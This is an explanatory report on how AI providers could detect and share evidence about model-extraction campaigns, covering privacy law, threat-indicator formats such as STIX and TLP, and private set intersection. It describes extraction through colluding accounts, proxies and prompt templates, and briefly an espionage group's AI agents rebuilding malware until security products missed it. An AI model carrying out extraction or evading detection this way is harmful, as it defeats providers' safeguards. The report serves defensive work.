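A covered company can't give content to anyone unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent. It can give account records, such as a name or network address, to another private company, but it can't give them to a government without a legal order, consent or another exception, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life.

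Under these rules, Cedar could send Alder the addresses of its 700 colluding accounts but not the prompts they sent. Cedar would need to be more careful if a government agency belonged to the same exchange. One exception lets a company disclose either kind of data to protect its own rights or property. Cedar might use this exception to report a campaign against its own model, but it would have a weaker case if it disclosed prompts mainly to protect Alder's model.

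Congress wrote the Act for email and data processing, and its application to AI services is unsettled. A prompt goes to a machine rather than to another person, but an API that processes text for customers may still count as a "remote computing service". The Act's protection for content on such a service depends partly on what the customer has allowed the company to do with that content. A cautious provider would treat prompts as protected.

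A prompt template that a provider has copied from a customer's prompts could count as content under the Act, which defines content to include information about a message's meaning. A hash of the prompt reveals less, but a court might still ask whether it conveys anything about the message. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share hashed prompts along with account indicators, network origins and patterns of behaviour.

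The 2015 Act can resolve this problem because it permits sharing cyber threat indicators despite other laws. If a prompt template is a cyber threat indicator, Cedar can send it to Alder. The dispute over whether extraction is a cyber threat therefore affects privacy as well as antitrust. If the 2015 Act lapses, the older restrictions will apply again.

### The GDPR's legitimate-interest ground

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, even if the companies are based elsewhere. A network address or an account number can be personal data under the GDPR if someone could reasonably connect it to a person.

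A company needs a legal ground for sharing such data. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", which applies only if the company or a third party has a legitimate interest, the sharing is necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

The first condition should be easy to meet, because the regulation's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. Cedar could also rely on Alder's interest, which the American exception for a company's own property doesn't clearly allow. The EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that even a commercial interest can qualify. That case involved a Dutch tennis association that had sold members' details to sponsors, and the court noted that the association could have asked its members first. Cedar couldn't usefully do the same, because asking a campaign's operators for permission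 would only warn them.

Necessity is harder to show. If Cedar can find the suspects it has in common with Alder without revealing its other customers, it will struggle to justify sending a complete list. The balance also depends on who is in the data. Sending 20 addresses that Cedar has already linked to stolen cards is easier to defend than sending the address of every customer who asked unusually many maths questions.

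Alder would have duties too, because a company that receives personal data from someone else must normally tell the people concerned within a month. It can delay or withhold the notice if giving it would seriously undermine its purpose in using the data, but it must be able to justify that choice. Prompts about a person's health, religion or politics have extra protection, and a legitimate interest alone doesn't permit a company to share them.

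The table applies these rules to things that Cedar might want to send Alder.

| What Cedar sends | Antitrust risk | Stored Communications Act | GDPR, if people in the EU are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of an extraction technique | Low | No restriction if it contains no customer's text | No restriction if it contains no personal data |
| Network addresses of suspect accounts | Fairly low | Allowed between companies; restricted for governments | Possible if necessary and proportionate |
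| Suspects' prompts | Higher if they reveal business plans | Needs consent or another exception | Difficult, especially for sensitive subjects |
| Its full customer list | High | Allowed between companies | Very hard to justify as necessary |

### Should providers block customers together?

The security argument for joint blocking is that it would stop a campaign from moving its queries to another company. If all the companies blocked the 3,000 colluding accounts on the same day, the operators would have no working accounts until they bought more.

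Just Security adds a broader reason. If several companies have similarly strong models, a Chinese lab needs access to only one. The lab may then release a copy for anyone to download, without the monitoring the original developer uses to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. Meserole told Congress that America's lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. That estimate comes from an organisation whose members would benefit from action against distillation, and it doesn't show how much of the loss joint blocking could prevent.

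The case against joint blocking is that it would help dominant firms restrict competition. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people largely regard distillation as legitimate when researchers aren't trying to compete commercially with the company whose model they use. So for paid, openly registered accounts, the offence may largely be building a rival product. If the biggest developers enforced a ban on this together, a start-up that violated one company's terms could lose access to all the leading models. The Forum's members include several of those developers and no start-ups, so the companies most at risk would have no say in how joint blocking worked.

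Customers who copied nothing could also suffer. The routing service sends both honest customers and 300 colluding accounts to Alder and Cedar. If both companies cut it off, the honest customers would have to find another supplier. Some might choose Alder or Cedar, which would then have gained business by acting on a security lead.

The bill's burden of proof would offer some protection, but only if somebody sued. A customer banned by three providers in the same week can't tell whether the providers agreed on the ban, acted on one mistaken lead or found the same evidence separately. A lawsuit would be realistic only if providers kept records of each lead and of their own reasons for each ban.

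Fraud weakens the competition argument. A company that opens accounts with stolen cards can't reasonably complain that providers warned each other about the cards. For most campaigns reported in 2026, providers could share evidence of fraud and decide separately whom to ban. This would be somewhat slower than an agreed ban, but a customer wrongly suspected by one provider could still be cleared by another.

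## What can a shared indicator contain?

If Cedar decides to warn Alder about colluding accounts, the two companies need a common format for the warning. The security industry already has one, with standard fields for a suspicious address, how long the suspicion holds, how sure the sender is and who may see the warning. But it has no standard fields for payment cards, prompts or the behaviour of a group of accounts, which are often better evidence of extraction than an address.

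### How STIX describes a threat

The US Department of Homeland Security wrote the original specification for Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) and later gave it to OASIS, an industry standards body. OASIS (2021) announced version 2.1 in June of that year. *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (OASIS, 2025), a corrected draft of the standard, describes a threat as a set of linked objects. Domain objects record analysts' conclusions, such as that a campaign exists, and cyber-observable objects record facts, such as a network address. Relationship objects connect the others. One type, the sighting, lets a company report that it has seen something another company described.

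An indicator is a domain object that contains a pattern, which is a rule that software can compare with a company's logs. STIX has its own pattern language, but an indicator can also use another, as the threat-intelligence software company dogesec explains. One option is a regular expression, which matches any text of a given form.

### A record of an invented campaign

Suppose Cedar finds that many of its 700 colluding accounts connect through one proxy server and signed up with email addresses at one domain. It could send Alder this indicator, in which dots replace the ends of the long identifiers:

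```json
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "spec_version": "2.1",
  "id": "indicator--7c1e...",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--c3f7...",
  "created": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-01T09:00:00.000Z",
  "name": "Proxy and sign-up domain of an extraction campaign",
  "indicator_types": ["anonymization"],
  "pattern": "[ipv4-addr:value = '203.0.113.45' OR domain-name:value = 'tokens.example']",
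  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-11-28T00:00:00Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-12T00:00:00Z",
  "confidence": 75,
  "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--939a..."]
}
```

The first two fields give the kind of object and the version of STIX. The `id` is a unique label that other objects can refer to, and `created_by_ref` points to an object that describes Cedar. Cedar can leave out that reference to stay anonymous.

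The `created` and `modified` times are the same because this is the first version. Cedar can correct the record by issuing a new version with the same `id`, or withdraw it by marking it as revoked. Only the creator can do either, so if the address turns out to belong to a university, Alder can publish an "opinion" object explaining why it disagrees, but still depends on Cedar to withdraw the original.

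The `name` is for human readers. The value in `indicator_types` comes from a suggested list, on which "anonymization" covers proxies and similar services.

The `pattern` matches if either the address or the domain appears, and `pattern_type` identifies the language the rule is written in. The pattern doesn't specify where to look for the domain. Alder would have to know to check the email addresses in its account records, because a log of API requests probably wouldn't contain the domain.

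The `valid_from` and `valid_until` fields limit the indicator to two weeks. The end date is optional, and an indicator without one never formally expires. Because both clues are in one record, they expire together. The proxy may have a new tenant within days, while the campaign could keep its domain for a year, so Cedar would do better to write a separate indicator for each.

The `confidence` value shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how sure Cedar is that its information is correct. In the standard's simplest table for converting verbal ratings into numbers, 70 or more counts as high. A value of 75 doesn't mean that 75% of matching accounts are colluding. Cedar could be almost certain that a campaign uses a proxy even if most of the proxy's users are innocent. If Alder's software banned every account that matched a high-confidence indicator, it could therefore ban many innocent users.

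The last field, `object_marking_refs`, points to a sharing restriction, in this case one that keeps the record inside the companies that receive it.

Cedar would normally add a campaign object and an "indicates" relationship from the indicator to the campaign. Birch could then link its own indicators to the same campaign. To name the company behind the campaign, Cedar would add a separate relationship to a "threat actor" object. It can leave that out, so providers can pool evidence about a group of accounts without agreeing on who controls them.

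### Delivering the record

TAXII, the Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information, is a companion protocol for sending STIX records between companies over HTTPS, the encrypted connection web browsers use. A coordinating body runs a server that holds collections of records. Cedar's software adds a record to a collection, and Alder's software regularly checks for new records.

OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII* explains that the operator can organise collections around groups that trust each other. Alder and Cedar could share one collection, and a second, less sensitive one could also be open to Birch and the routing service. A planned feature called "channels" would push new records to subscribers, but version 2.1 only reserves the name. Alder therefore learns of a new proxy only when its software next checks for updates, which it could do every few minutes.

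HTTPS protects records from outsiders in transit, but the body that runs the server can read them. TAXII therefore does not keep Cedar's suspects secret from the coordinating body.

### Who may see it

The colour labels that FS-ISAC's members use come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains it. According to CISA (2023), security teams had used the labels for nearly two decades, and FIRST published version 2.0 in August 2022.

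Version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* renames the public label from WHITE to CLEAR and adds AMBER+STRICT, a stricter form of AMBER. AMBER lets a recipient share information on a need-to-know basis with its own staff and its clients, meaning the people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from it. A cloud platform such as Birch may sell these services to thousands of companies, and the campaign's operators could be among them. AMBER+STRICT, the restriction in Cedar's record, keeps the information inside Birch.

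RED is for named individuals only, so it suits a conversation between two investigators but not an automated feed. CLEAR suits general warnings, and WaterISAC used it when passing on the US agencies' September advisory.

OASIS approved STIX 2.1 a year before TLP 2.0 appeared, so the standard's built-in markings use the older TLP colours. OASIS later added the new labels through an extension, and Cedar's record uses that extension.

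A label does not guarantee that recipients will follow it. FIRST leaves the use of TLP in automated systems to the designers of those systems, and OASIS treats support for markings as optional, so a product can conform to STIX and still ignore them. A group of providers would need a contract that makes the labels binding. The group could also require software that passes the tests in OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0*, which cover the exchange of markings and confidence values.

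TLP also controls only who sees information, not what they do with it. Cedar might want Alder to investigate the proxy quietly, because a wave of bans would alert the operators while Cedar was still tracing them. FIRST's *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition* lets a sender attach obligations to a record, including limits on whether recipients may take action that outsiders could notice. For providers, a useful condition would be that no recipient bans an account based on a shared indicator alone.

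### What STIX lacks for extraction

The standard defines 18 kinds of observable. Several, such as Windows registry keys and running processes, are useful mainly for finding malware on a computer. None of them is a prompt, a payment card or a request to an AI model.

Prompt templates are the easiest gap to work around. A provider could turn a fixed prompt, like the one Anthropic found in Alibaba's requests, into a regular expression and send it as an indicator's pattern. But Alder's software would need separate instructions to run the expression on prompts instead of, say, network traffic. The expression would also miss the prompt if the operators reworded it.

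A STIX pattern can require an event to occur a certain number of times within a period, or one event to follow another. Such a pattern would catch an address that appears 500 times in an hour, but not 1,200 accounts that each send 60 prompts a day and all pause at the same moment, because the shared pause is visible only when the accounts are compared.

Besides the missing field, payment details can be hard to match between providers. A merchant often stores a token, a code that stands in for a card number, and payment processors commonly give each merchant a different token for the same card. Alder and Cedar could therefore have the same card on file and find no match when they compare tokens. They would need a processor to give them both the same fingerprint for that card.

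STIX has an object for a user account, and another that can group several objects. But Cedar's account numbers don't identify accounts at Alder. Alder could instead use a description of the group, such as its size, when the accounts were created and how much each one sends. Cedar can put this in a free-text field for an analyst to read, but Alder's software couldn't reliably search for it.

The US agencies' advice relies heavily on this kind of evidence. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists signs to monitor, including unusual ratios of subscriptions to usage, usage spikes and repetitive prompts. Large business customers can produce some of the same signs, so a useful record would have to describe a combination of them in enough detail for a recipient to rule out an ordinary business.

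### Extensions and MITRE ATLAS

A group of providers can add objects or fields that STIX lacks by publishing an extension definition, which names each addition and specifies what it may contain. They could define an "account group" object with a rounded number of accounts, the period in which they appeared, the typical daily volume and the kinds of task requested. They could also add a prompt-template object, which software would use to search prompts and which would specify how close a match must be.

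Support for extensions is also optional, so every member would have to install the same one. That is much easier for a handful of AI companies than for the 5,000 firms in FS-ISAC. Agreeing on definitions is harder. If Alder groups accounts that share a card, but Cedar groups only accounts that share both a card and a device, their group sizes won't be comparable.

MISP, an open-source platform for sharing threat information, has some of the missing definitions. It includes data types for payment-card and bank-account numbers, and a template for recording AI chat prompts. Providers could borrow these instead of writing their own.

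ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, already provides a shared vocabulary for methods. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists extraction as a technique called "Extract AI Model", and has other entries for setting up accounts, gaining access through an API and stealing AI intellectual property. MITRE rates all four as "Realized", meaning attackers have used them in practice.

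Investigators have begun to describe extraction campaigns in these terms. PromptRiskDB's *Model Distillation Campaigns Targeting Anthropic Claude* breaks the February campaigns into seven steps and links each to catalogued attack methods. The US agencies used ATLAS in their September advisory, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* notes that ATLAS is also available in STIX, so Cedar could link its campaign object directly to the technique. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security response centre, publishes a version for labelling records in MISP.

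These labels would help Alder sort the warnings it receives but not find accounts, because every extraction campaign would have the same label. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, a page in its companion catalogue of defences, defines no digital artifacts (traces that a defender could look for) for the technique. MITRE's description would also fit authorised distillation, except that it calls the people who do it adversaries, so the record would need to include evidence of fraud elsewhere.

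### Which indicators are worth sharing?

The best indicator would last for months, match only colluding accounts and reveal nothing about anyone else. The table ranks five types of indicator on each quality, with 1 as the best. The rankings are judgements based on the reported campaigns, not measurements.

| Indicator | How long it lasts | How strongly it points to a campaign | How little it reveals about users |
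|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | 5: hours for a home proxy, longer for a rented server | 3: good if the operators control it, poor if others share it | 4: can lead to a household or employer |
| Email pattern | 3: until the operators change their sign-up software | 4: many honest people use disposable addresses | 2: little, if it omits full addresses |
| Payment token | 4: until the operators switch cards | 2: strong if one card pays for many accounts | 5: identifies a cardholder, who may be a fraud victim |
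| Prompt template | 2: until the operators rewrite it | 1: strong if the text is long and unusual | 3: little, if it contains only the operators' words |
| Behavioural summary | 1: until the operators change how they work | 5: ordinary groups can behave alike | 1: least, if it describes a large group |

Network addresses are the easiest indicators to share, but also the easiest to misread. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit node, a server through which a privacy service sends its customers' traffic, in two of three linked Chinese surveillance cases. This helped connect the operations, but other customers using the node may have had nothing to do with them.

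Email patterns are similarly ambiguous. An account that turned out to be a reseller's relay had a randomly generated address created shortly before use, but Apple's Hide My Email feature also generates random addresses for people who don't want spam.

A prompt template is strong evidence because two unrelated customers are unlikely to write the same long, odd instruction. But the template must be the operators' own text. If a relay adds a fixed instruction to its customers' requests, Cedar should share the instruction and remove everything the customers wrote. Cedar should also check that the template isn't part of a popular coding tool, because such a tool would put the same words into the prompts of thousands of honest users.

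Templates and addresses may not stay useful as indicators for as long in future. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Rewriting a prompt is much easier than rebuilding malware, so an extraction campaign could automate the same cycle.

Behavioural summaries last longer because operators can't change their methods as easily. To hide that its accounts all do the same kind of work, an operator has to spread the work over more accounts or pay for unrelated requests. But some group of ordinary users will usually fit a summary too, which is the weakness Khilar measured in query monitoring. Alder's analysts can best use a summary to decide what to look for once they have found a few accounts through a stronger indicator.

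Combining two indicators can remove most of the innocent matches. In the earlier example, Cedar's addresses matched 500 accounts at Alder, of which 360 were colluding and 140 belonged to students. Suppose a prompt template matches 90% of the colluding accounts and 2% of the students. If Alder requires both matches, it loses 36 colluding accounts but keeps the other 324 and only about three students, so the innocent share falls from 28% to about 1%. The gain would be much smaller if the template were a common way of asking maths questions, because many of the students would match it too.

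### Different evidence for different recipients

Anthropic's handling of the dating-app fraud shows how a company can share different evidence with different recipients. It published only details that others could use, about infrastructure it believed the operators controlled. The list had three domains, a proxy address, a server on Google's cloud, two app identifiers and ten brand names. Anthropic said it had seen the proxy in April 2026, but it published the list in September, so a reader would have to check whether the operators still used that address.

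Anthropic gave only Apple and Google the identities of the apps' publishers and the details of how the apps had evaded store review, because those two companies run the stores that distributed the apps. The public report describes the evasion in outline. One component became active only during a review, and the studio varied the names inside its code so that the stores wouldn't notice how similar the apps were. Other app stores could learn the techniques from this outline, but a fraudster would still lack the working details. AI companies whose models the studio had used received a third set of findings, about the use of their own models.

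Under the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), the published list would be marked CLEAR, and AMBER+STRICT would suit the details for Apple, Google and the AI companies. Each recipient would get the evidence it could use. Apple can remove a publisher from its store, but an AI developer has little use for the publisher's name.

Cedar could divide its evidence about the extraction campaign in the same way. It could publish a description of the technique, send the proxy address and prompt template to Alder and Birch, and give card details only to the payment processor that handled them. It would not need to share its customers' conversations with anyone.

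The drawback of this approach is that the sender has to know which information each recipient needs. If Cedar doesn't realise that 300 of the accounts are at the routing service, the routing service gets only the public description, which contains nothing it could search for in its login and payment records.

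## How can providers find shared suspects without revealing their customer lists?

Cedar could compare its list of suspects with other companies' lists to find out which of them a campaign is also using. But a list of suspects is also a partial customer list, and some of the customers on it will be innocent. Private set intersection (PSI) is a cryptographic protocol that finds the entries two or more lists share without revealing the rest. It is already fast enough for the lists AI providers would want to compare, but it finds only exact matches, and campaigns keep changing their addresses and cards. A participant can also enter guesses in place of suspects to learn who is on another provider's list.

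### Why swapping hashed lists fails

Alder and Cedar could more simply hash every entry and swap the results, but this would not keep their addresses private. An address on both lists would appear as the same code. Although reversing a hash is impractical, Alder could hash every possible address and look for the results on Cedar's list. IPv4, the older and still common standard for network addresses, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which Alder could hash in about four seconds at a billion hashes a second.

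Other identifiers are not much safer. In *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, Hagen, Weinert and colleagues (2022) used a password-cracking program to run through every mobile phone number in the world in under 150 seconds. A typical payment card number has 16 digits, but the first six or more identify the issuer and the last is a check digit. That leaves at most a billion possibilities for each issuer's prefix, which such a program could try in about a second.

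The FTC's *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024) warns companies not to treat hashed personal data as anonymous. It gives the example of BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling. Providers that swapped suspects' hashed email addresses would probably face much the same legal risk as if they swapped the addresses themselves.

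Alder and Cedar could use a deliberately slow hash. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Google system whose hash takes about 0.7 seconds per item on an ordinary processor. At that speed, hashing every IPv4 address would take one processor core 95 years but 10,000 cores only three and a half days, and a cloud platform has far more cores than that. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from guessing. But both companies would need the key to get matching hashes, so each could still work out the other's list by guessing.

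### How Diffie-Hellman PSI works

The solution is to give each company its own secret key and make the final code depend on both, so Alder can't work out the code for a guessed address without the other company's help. One of the oldest ways to do this is Diffie-Hellman PSI, named after the key-exchange method it builds on.

Suppose Alder suspects X and Y, and Birch suspects Y and Z. X, Y and Z could be addresses, cards or anything else both companies record in the same form. The example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which means dividing every result by 23 and keeping only the remainder.

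1. Both companies apply the same public formula to turn their items into numbers. X becomes 2, Y becomes 3 and Z becomes 13.
2. Alder raises its numbers to a secret exponent, 3. It gets 8 for X and 4 for Y (27 minus 23), and sends both to Birch.
3. Birch raises Alder's values to its own secret exponent, 5, and returns the results, 16 and 12, in the same order.
4. Birch also raises its own numbers to the fifth power. It gets 13 for Y and 4 for Z, and sends them to Alder in random order.
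5. Alder raises Birch's values to the third power and gets 12 and 18.

| Item | Starting number | After its owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's X | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Alder's Y | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Birch's Y | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Birch's Z | 13 | 4 | 18 |

Alder now compares 16 and 12 with 12 and 18. Only 12 is in both pairs, and Alder knows that its own 12 came from Y. The two copies of Y match because the order of the exponents makes no difference:

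$$(h^a)^b = (h^b)^a = h^{ab}$$

Here $h$ is the item's starting number, and $a$ and $b$ are the secret exponents. The providers have to apply both exponents before comparing values, because after only one, Alder's Y and Birch's Z both happen to be 4 even though they are different items.

Alder learns that Birch also suspects Y and has one other suspect, but not that the other suspect is Z. Birch learns only that Alder has two suspects, unless Alder shares the result.

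With a modulus of 23, Alder could find Birch's exponent by trying every possibility, and could then test guesses. Real systems do the calculation in far larger sets of numbers, called groups. *Practical Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Mahdavi, Humphries and colleagues, 2020) uses a prime of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Google's system uses an elliptic curve, a different kind of group in which much shorter numbers give comparable protection.

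The security rests on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. Take a public number $g$ and random secret exponents $a$, $b$ and $c$. The assumption is that no feasible calculation can distinguish

$$(g^a,\ g^b,\ g^{ab}) \quad \text{from} \quad (g^a,\ g^b,\ g^c)$$

noticeably better than chance. If it holds, Birch's values for unshared items look random to Alder. Nobody has proved the assumption, and a large enough quantum computer would break it. A company that kept the values from an old comparison might then be able to unmask them, so the companies should agree to delete them.

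### Counting matches and attaching evidence

A small change to the protocol reveals only how many suspects the companies share. In step 3, Birch returns Alder's values in random order. Alder still finds one match but can't tell whether it is X or Y. Two companies could use this to find out whether they face the same campaign before their lawyers agree to anything more. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) also mentions a variant that adds up numbers attached to the matches. Alder could use it to learn how many prompts the shared suspects had sent to Birch, without learning who they are.

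Even a count of matches can expose an individual customer. If Alder submitted one real company's address along with 999 random strings, a count of one would reveal that Birch had that company on its list.

A variant that Microsoft calls labelled PSI is more useful for investigators because it attaches data to each match. Cedar could attach to each address the context that Alder's analysts need, and Alder could read it only for the addresses it also holds. Thomas and colleagues suggest encrypting the attached data with a key computed from the item itself. That works for a username and password together, but anyone could guess a network address and compute its key, so Cedar would have to compute the key from a value that also depends on its secret exponent.

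### When at least three companies hold the same item

If four companies run ordinary PSI together, they find only the items that all four hold. They would miss a proxy that the campaign used at Alder, Birch and Cedar but not at the routing service. An over-threshold protocol instead reveals an item when at least a chosen number of companies hold it.

The main designs use Shamir's secret sharing, which relies on the fact that a curve of a given kind is fixed by a certain number of points. For a threshold of three, the curve is a parabola. Each address gets its own parabola, always one that equals zero at $x = 0$, and each company that holds the address computes one point on it. Suppose the parabola for a certain proxy is $P(x) = x^2 + 2x$. Alder computes the point at 1 and gets 3, Birch computes the point at 2 and gets 8, and Cedar computes the point at 3 and gets 15. They send these values,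 called shares, to a collector, which calculates

$$P(0) = 3P(1) - 3P(2) + P(3) = 9 - 24 + 15 = 0$$

The zero shows that all three shares belong to the same address. If Cedar's share had come from another address and been 20, the result would have been 5. Two shares alone reveal nothing, because a parabola with $P(0) = 0$ exists for any pair of values. The collector never sees the address. It tells each company which of that company's entries matched, and the company looks the entry up in its own list. Real protocols use very large numbers and remainders, so a false zero is extremely unlikely.

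The companies must all compute the same parabola for an address without telling each other the address. In the protocol by Mahdavi and colleagues, a "key holder" helps each company compute its shares, using blinding like that in Diffie-Hellman PSI. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) describes a simpler option in which the companies share a secret key that the collector doesn't have. But if one company gave the collector that key, the two could test guesses against everyone's list.

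The slow part is finding the shares that belong together, since the collector can't see which address each came from. Mahdavi and colleagues had the companies sort their shares into bins, but the collector still had to try many combinations in each bin. Arpaci and colleagues use tables with one share per slot, and every company tries to put a given address in the same slot. For each slot, the collector then only has to try combinations of companies. When two of a company's addresses map to the same slot, the table keeps only one, so each company fills 20 tables, each arranged differently. This keeps the chance of missing a match below about one in a trillion.

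The method was tested on a week of real logs from 54 Canadian research and education institutions in a joint security programme run by the network operator CANARIE. The task was to find, every hour, outside addresses that had connected to at least three institutions. The table compares the method's running times with those of the other two protocols.

| Protocol | Parties | Threshold | Items per party | Time | Part timed |
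|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 10 | 4 | 1,024 | 3 to 9 minutes | Matching only |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | 7 | 3 | 1 million | Over 4 hours | Matching only, extrapolated |
| Arpaci and colleagues, average hour | 33 | 3 | Up to 144,045 | 170 seconds | Matching only |
| Arpaci and colleagues, slowest hour | 40 | 3 | Up to 220,011 | 438 seconds | Matching only |
| Yang and colleagues, faster version | 5 | 3 | 16,384 | 1.73 seconds | Whole protocol |
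| Yang and colleagues, faster version | 5 | 3 | 262,144 | 24.76 seconds | Whole protocol |
| Yang and colleagues, safer version | 5 | 3 | 65,536 | 208 seconds | Whole protocol |

The times come from different machines, and the matching times exclude share creation. In the protocol by Mahdavi and colleagues, creating a share took about 0.6 seconds at a threshold of three. A company with a million items would need about a week to create its shares one at a time, although it could create many in parallel. When Yang and colleagues reran that protocol with five parties and 16,384 items each, it took over seven hours, nearly all spent creating shares. Yang and colleagues ran all the parties on one server, so their own times leave out real network delays.

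Even so, a handful of AI providers with thousands of suspects each could finish a comparison within minutes. They would have to decide how much collusion to guard against. At a threshold of three, the faster version by Yang and colleagues is secure only if no two providers share what they have seen. The safer version protects an honest provider even if all the others collude.

In both versions, one company, the leader, also learns which participants hold each match. If Alder were the leader, it would know to call Birch and Cedar about a shared proxy. But it would also learn which of its competitors a wrongly suspected customer uses.

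The Canadian detection rule would not transfer as easily as the cryptography. Arpaci and colleagues cite earlier work in which the three-institution rule caught 95% of attacks that hit several institutions. The rule works because legitimate outside computers seldom connect to internal machines at three universities within an hour. But a programmer may use AI models from three providers in an hour, and everyone in the same office may share that programmer's IP address. If providers entered all their users' addresses, the protocol would mostly find ordinary people. Providers should therefore count an item towards the threshold only if they have separate grounds to suspect it.

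### PSI in use: checking for stolen passwords

Hundreds of thousands of people have used a related system, Google's password-breach check. It compares one username and password with a list of over four billion stolen and leaked pairs.

The user's browser hashes the username and password together and raises the hash to a secret exponent. It sends this value to Google, along with the first two bytes of the hash. Google raises the value to its own secret exponent and sends it back. It also sends every stored entry that has the same two bytes, raised to the same Google exponent. The browser then removes its own exponent from the returned value and looks for a match among the entries. Google doesn't learn the password or whether the browser found a match.

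Over four weeks in early 2019, 667,716 people installed the extension. It checked about 21 million logins and found that 1.5% used stolen details. A typical check took 8.5 seconds, about half of it for the slow hash, and Google paid about $0.19 per thousand checks. People changed their password after 26% of the warnings.

The two bytes save Google from sending the whole list, but they reveal some information. Thomas and colleagues estimated that at least 357,000 username-password pairs would share any given two bytes. The protection would be much weaker for network addresses, because only about 65,000 IPv4 addresses would share the same two bytes, and few of those would belong to an AI provider's customers. Providers should leave this shortcut out, which is practical because their lists are much shorter than Google's.

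Browser makers have since adopted the idea more widely. Wright and Mooney (2020) reported in *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* that Google was building its check into Chrome itself. Microsoft's *Password Monitor* describes a similar feature in Edge that uses PSI based on homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it.

These systems show that PSI can work for large numbers of people. But in each, a single company runs the server and its users check their own passwords. A comparison between competitors needs more protection against dishonest queries. The Canadian programme was closer to what AI providers need, but its members were still sending CANARIE their logs unencrypted when Arpaci and colleagues wrote about it.

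### Identifiers that almost match

PSI treats two items as different if they differ by even a single character. An email address with a capital letter at Alder won't match the same address in lower case at Cedar. Companies can fix this by normalising their data, which means putting every item into an agreed form before the comparison.

Google's system converts usernames to lowercase and drops the domain from email addresses. This can make two strangers with the same username at different email services look like one person. That does little harm in a password check, because the password has to match as well. If Alder and Cedar compared email addresses this way, they could mistake an honest customer for a suspect.

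Network addresses involve a similar compromise. Alder and Cedar could replace each address with its block of 256 neighbouring addresses. They would then recognise a campaign that moved between servers in the same block, but would also match other customers renting servers there. They could instead enter the exact address and the block as separate items, and treat a match on the block alone as weaker evidence.

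A home IP address may pass to another household, so the companies could add a date to each item and match an address only if both saw it on the same day. To allow a day's difference, Cedar could enter each address under three dates. Entering both the exact address and its block under each date would turn 20,000 sightings into up to 120,000 items, still fewer than the largest Canadian lists in an average hour.

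Normalisation can't help if a campaign uses different addresses at each company. Suppose a proxy service has a million home connections and randomly assigns one to each of the 1,200 colluding accounts at Alder and the 700 at Cedar. On average, fewer than one address would appear on both lists. If the service had only 10,000 connections, about 84 would. A lack of matches is therefore weak evidence that two companies are facing different campaigns.

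To recognise reworded prompts, companies would need fuzzy matching, which looks for items that are similar rather than identical. *BinaryShield* (2025) describes a method for comparing suspicious prompts across AI services that cannot share the text. The method removes personal details and turns each prompt into a string of bits, called a fingerprint, so that similar prompts get similar strings. It then flips some bits at random before the fingerprint leaves the service, so a recipient can't be sure that any particular bit is genuine.

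The random flips also make matching harder. If each service flipped a quarter of the bits, two fingerprints of the same prompt would agree on only 62.5% of bits on average, while those of unrelated prompts would agree on about half. Long fingerprints could still distinguish identical prompts from unrelated ones, but a reworded prompt would match the original at a rate between those two. Unlike PSI, this method gives recipients every fingerprint, including those that match nothing. Recipients could compute fingerprints for prompts they already knew and look for close matches.

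Providers could keep PSI's protection by splitting each fingerprint into pieces and entering each piece as a separate item. Suppose a 64-bit fingerprint has four pieces of 16 bits, and rewording a prompt has a 5% chance of changing each bit. At least one piece would stay unchanged about 90% of the time. But two unrelated prompts would share a piece about once in 16,000 comparisons. If Alder and Cedar each entered 10,000 prompts, they would make 100 million comparisons and get about 6,000 false matches. They could remove most of these by requiring two matching pieces, but would then miss more of the reworded prompts.

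### Guesses in place of suspects

Most PSI protocols assume that participants are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the steps but try to learn what they can from the messages. Stronger protocols also stop participants from departing from the steps. But Arpaci and colleagues warn that even these can't stop someone from entering false items to find out whether others hold them. Cedar could still test the 500 customers it hopes to win against Alder's list.

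Messaging apps let users check whether the people in their address book have an account, and large-scale guessing already works against this feature. Hagen and colleagues queried 10% of US mobile numbers on WhatsApp and all of them on Signal. Better encryption of each query would not have prevented this, because the guessing relied only on results the apps were designed to return.

How much a guess reveals depends on what the other company has entered. If Alder enters only its suspects, Cedar's guesses can expose only suspects. But the two would then find only accounts that both already suspected, so Alder would get no new accounts to expand from.

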